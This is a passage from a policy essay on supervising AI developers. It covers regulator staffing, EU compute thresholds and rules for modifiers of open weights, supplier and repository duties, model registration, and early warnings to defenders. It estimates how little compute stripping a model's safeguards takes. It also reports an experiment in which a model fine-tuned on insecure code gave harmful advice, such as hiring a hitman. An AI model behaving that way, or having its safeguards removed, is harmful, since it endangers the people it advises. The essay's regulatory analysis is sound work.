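An AI regulator could also keep some officials in reserve. If it assigned one person to each of the 32 lesser developers, it would have 16 left, enough to form a full team as soon as one of those developers reached the frontier. The regulator would have to keep those 16 positions filled. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wanted a dedicated team for Signature Bank, which also failed in March 2023, but had too few examiners to staff it adequately, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*.

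The regulator also needs early notice that a firm is about to change tiers. The Fed moved a bank up only when its average assets over four quarters had reached $100 billion, so a fast-growing bank moved late. The American state AI laws could cause a similar delay, because their heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue in the previous calendar year. A company whose revenue rose sharply in January might avoid those duties until the following January. EU officials get more warning because a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold.

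### Checks before anyone publishes weights

Since nobody can recall published weights, officials who want to prevent harm from an open-weight model must examine it before its developer releases it.

A useful check would have to cover more than the uses the developer intends. Testers would train away the model's refusals, connect it to hacking tools and see what it could do, because some users will do the same. They would also compare it with models already available, since blocking one more model with the same skills would protect hardly anyone. If they found a new danger, the regulator could delay publication of the weights while defenders prepared, or require the developer to keep them private.

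The case for a check is that officials can't undo a release they wrongly allowed, whereas they can approve a model a month after wrongly holding it back. But delays also hurt researchers and small businesses that rely on open models, and a slow regulator could entrench the large companies that sell closed ones.

Officials would have time to check only the strongest models. If each check took five people four weeks, checking 15 models a year would take six or seven full-time testers, while checking 200 would take nearly 90, more than half of the regulator's 160 staff.

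EU law currently puts some of its lightest duties on open models. If a model is below the upper tier and meets the conditions for a free and open-source licence, its developer need not keep technical documentation for the authorities, and a foreign developer need not appoint a representative in the EU. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. These exemptions end if the model enters the upper tier. Several strong Chinese models of early 2026 were probably below that tier, so they could have qualified if their licences met the conditions.

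A mandatory check could stop a domestic company from publishing a dangerous model. It might also influence a foreign developer, because the European Commission considers that a developer places a model on the EU market when it uploads the weights to a public repository. The developer could avoid this by clearly excluding the EU. Any company that then built the model into a product for Europeans would take on the duties of the model's provider. Respectable businesses would probably stay away from such a model, but a criminal could still download it.

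### When a modifier becomes responsible

Most people who modify published weights do so for harmless reasons, such as teaching a model the vocabulary of Dutch law. The EU treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guideline, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

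A modifier who doesn't know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it applies a third of the relevant threshold instead. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model in the upper tier and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same new data takes more compute for a larger model. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier who further trained all the model's parameters would need more than 5 trillion tokens to exceed one-third of the original compute. Removing the model's safeguards might take 100 million tokens, or 1/150,000 of the original compute.

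But a small amount of training can change a model's behaviour in dangerous ways. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a publicly available model on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects, such as hiring a hitman to deal with an unsatisfactory spouse, and nobody knows why.

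The European Commission accepts that few modifiers will pass the one-third compute threshold at present, and its *General FAQ* says they will become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". This keeps down the number of regulated firms. Kumar and Manning had warned that their forecasts might be too low if the law also covered companies that modify other developers' models. A lower threshold could have brought in thousands of small businesses, most of them harmless.

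Even with this test, the Commission will judge modifications case by case, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge points out, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law. A modifier who becomes the provider of an upper-tier model takes on the full safety duties. For a lower-tier model, the modifier has to document only the changes and the new training data.

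The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the risks of such large modifications. By the same reasoning, a developer should foresee the risks of at least some smaller modifications. A check before release could hold the developer to this by testing versions deliberately modified for attack. This would address the problem of pseudonymous modifiers better than the one-third test does, because officials can find the original developer.

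### Duties on shared suppliers

Many developers depend on a few suppliers, so a regulator could recover some of the advantages of a short list by supervising the suppliers instead. Suppose a second-tier developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^24 operations, and each of its chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It would need 2,000 chips for about ten weeks. If it rents them, the cloud company will notice such a large order and could report it to the regulator.

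The same duty would not catch someone who removes the safeguards from that model. At 1/150,000 of the original compute, the removal would take about 3.3 × 10^19 operations. One such chip could do that in roughly a day, although the model might need several chips to fit in memory. A cloud company could hardly distinguish that job from thousands of ordinary ones without inspecting its customers' data.

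Chip suppliers could identify large buyers earlier, perhaps before those buyers had trained anything. But the suppliers would not know what each buyer planned to train, and they could lose track of resold chips. Neither duty would reveal much about a foreign developer that trained at home on chips from a local supplier.

Model repositories are better placed to deal with foreign developers and modifiers. A popular repository could hold back large new models until someone had checked them, and remove modified versions that testers found dangerous. EU guidelines treat the person who uploads a model as its provider, even if another company hosts the repository, so making repositories do this would probably require a new law. These measures would slow casual misuse more than a determined attack, because anyone who already had the weights could share them through another site.

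Hadfield would also put a duty on buyers. In 2023, she and two colleagues suggested that developers register their most advanced models with the government before deploying them, and confidentially disclose what they know about the models' capabilities and risks. Commercial customers would face penalties for using a model without checking its registration, much as employers do for failing to check that a new worker may legally work in the country.

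This would give a foreign developer a strong reason to register, because unregistered models would lose their business customers. The government could also quickly halt a model's commercial use by suspending its registration. But criminals running private copies would ignore the register, and officials would have to give customers a reliable way to check a model's status, possibly every time they used it. Hadfield acknowledges that the design raises unresolved technical and legal questions.

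Another drawback of making suppliers of computing power report large training runs is that some would be reporting on their competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and also develop their own models. A regulator would have to make sure that they used the information only for these reports.

### Warning defenders first

Supervisors can warn defenders without knowing who will misuse a model. If supervisors find a dangerous skill in a leading developer's model, defenders can fix software, strengthen passwords or screen orders for dangerous biological materials before open-weight models gain the same skill.

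If the delay is 26 weeks and officials spend four weeks testing the skill, two deciding what to do and two contacting the right people, defenders have 18 weeks left. That may be enough to repair a widely used program, but not enough for a hospital that needs a year to replace old equipment. If the delay is only 13 weeks and officials take just as long, defenders have five weeks left.

Close supervision can give defenders more time if officials test a model while its developer is still using it internally. A team that started two months before release would finish the eight weeks of preparation by the time the model came out, leaving defenders the full 26 weeks. A regulator that waited for the developer's public safety report would lose that advantage.

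Officials must have the legal right to share what they learned at one company before they can warn others. A public warning could show attackers where to look, and even a repair can reveal the weakness, as the test with Firefox's security fixes showed. It is safer to first warn the companies that can make repairs, and to publish details only after users have installed the repairs.

Someone also has to act on the warning. The Fed's surveillance staff identified Silicon Valley Bank's investment losses in June 2022, about nine months before it failed, and kept warning about rising interest rates. According to the inspector general, the supervisors assigned to the bank did not give the problem enough attention. Most estimates put frontier developers' lead over open-weight models at less than nine months, so an AI regulator would need to decide beforehand who must respond to a warning and by when.

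Officials can also warn the other developers. If a leading model unexpectedly turns out to be able to attack water systems, the regulator could ask the 32 lesser developers to test for that skill before their next releases. One or two officials per firm could follow up on a request that specific. Under Hadfield's system, the government could suspend the registration of models whose developers had not yet tested for it.

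This approach fails if the leading supervised developers do not reach the capability first. A small company might train a model on specialised biological data and surpass them in that field while remaining far behind in general ability, or a foreign developer might take the overall lead. In either case, supervisors might learn of the danger only when the model became public. They would also have no head start if someone stole and published a leading developer's weights, or if someone modifying a model whose weights were already public discovered a dangerous skill in it.

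Testing important open-weight models as soon as they appear would limit the delay in these cases. Defenders would then start at about the same time as attackers, and would be safer only if they could fix weaknesses faster than attackers could exploit them.
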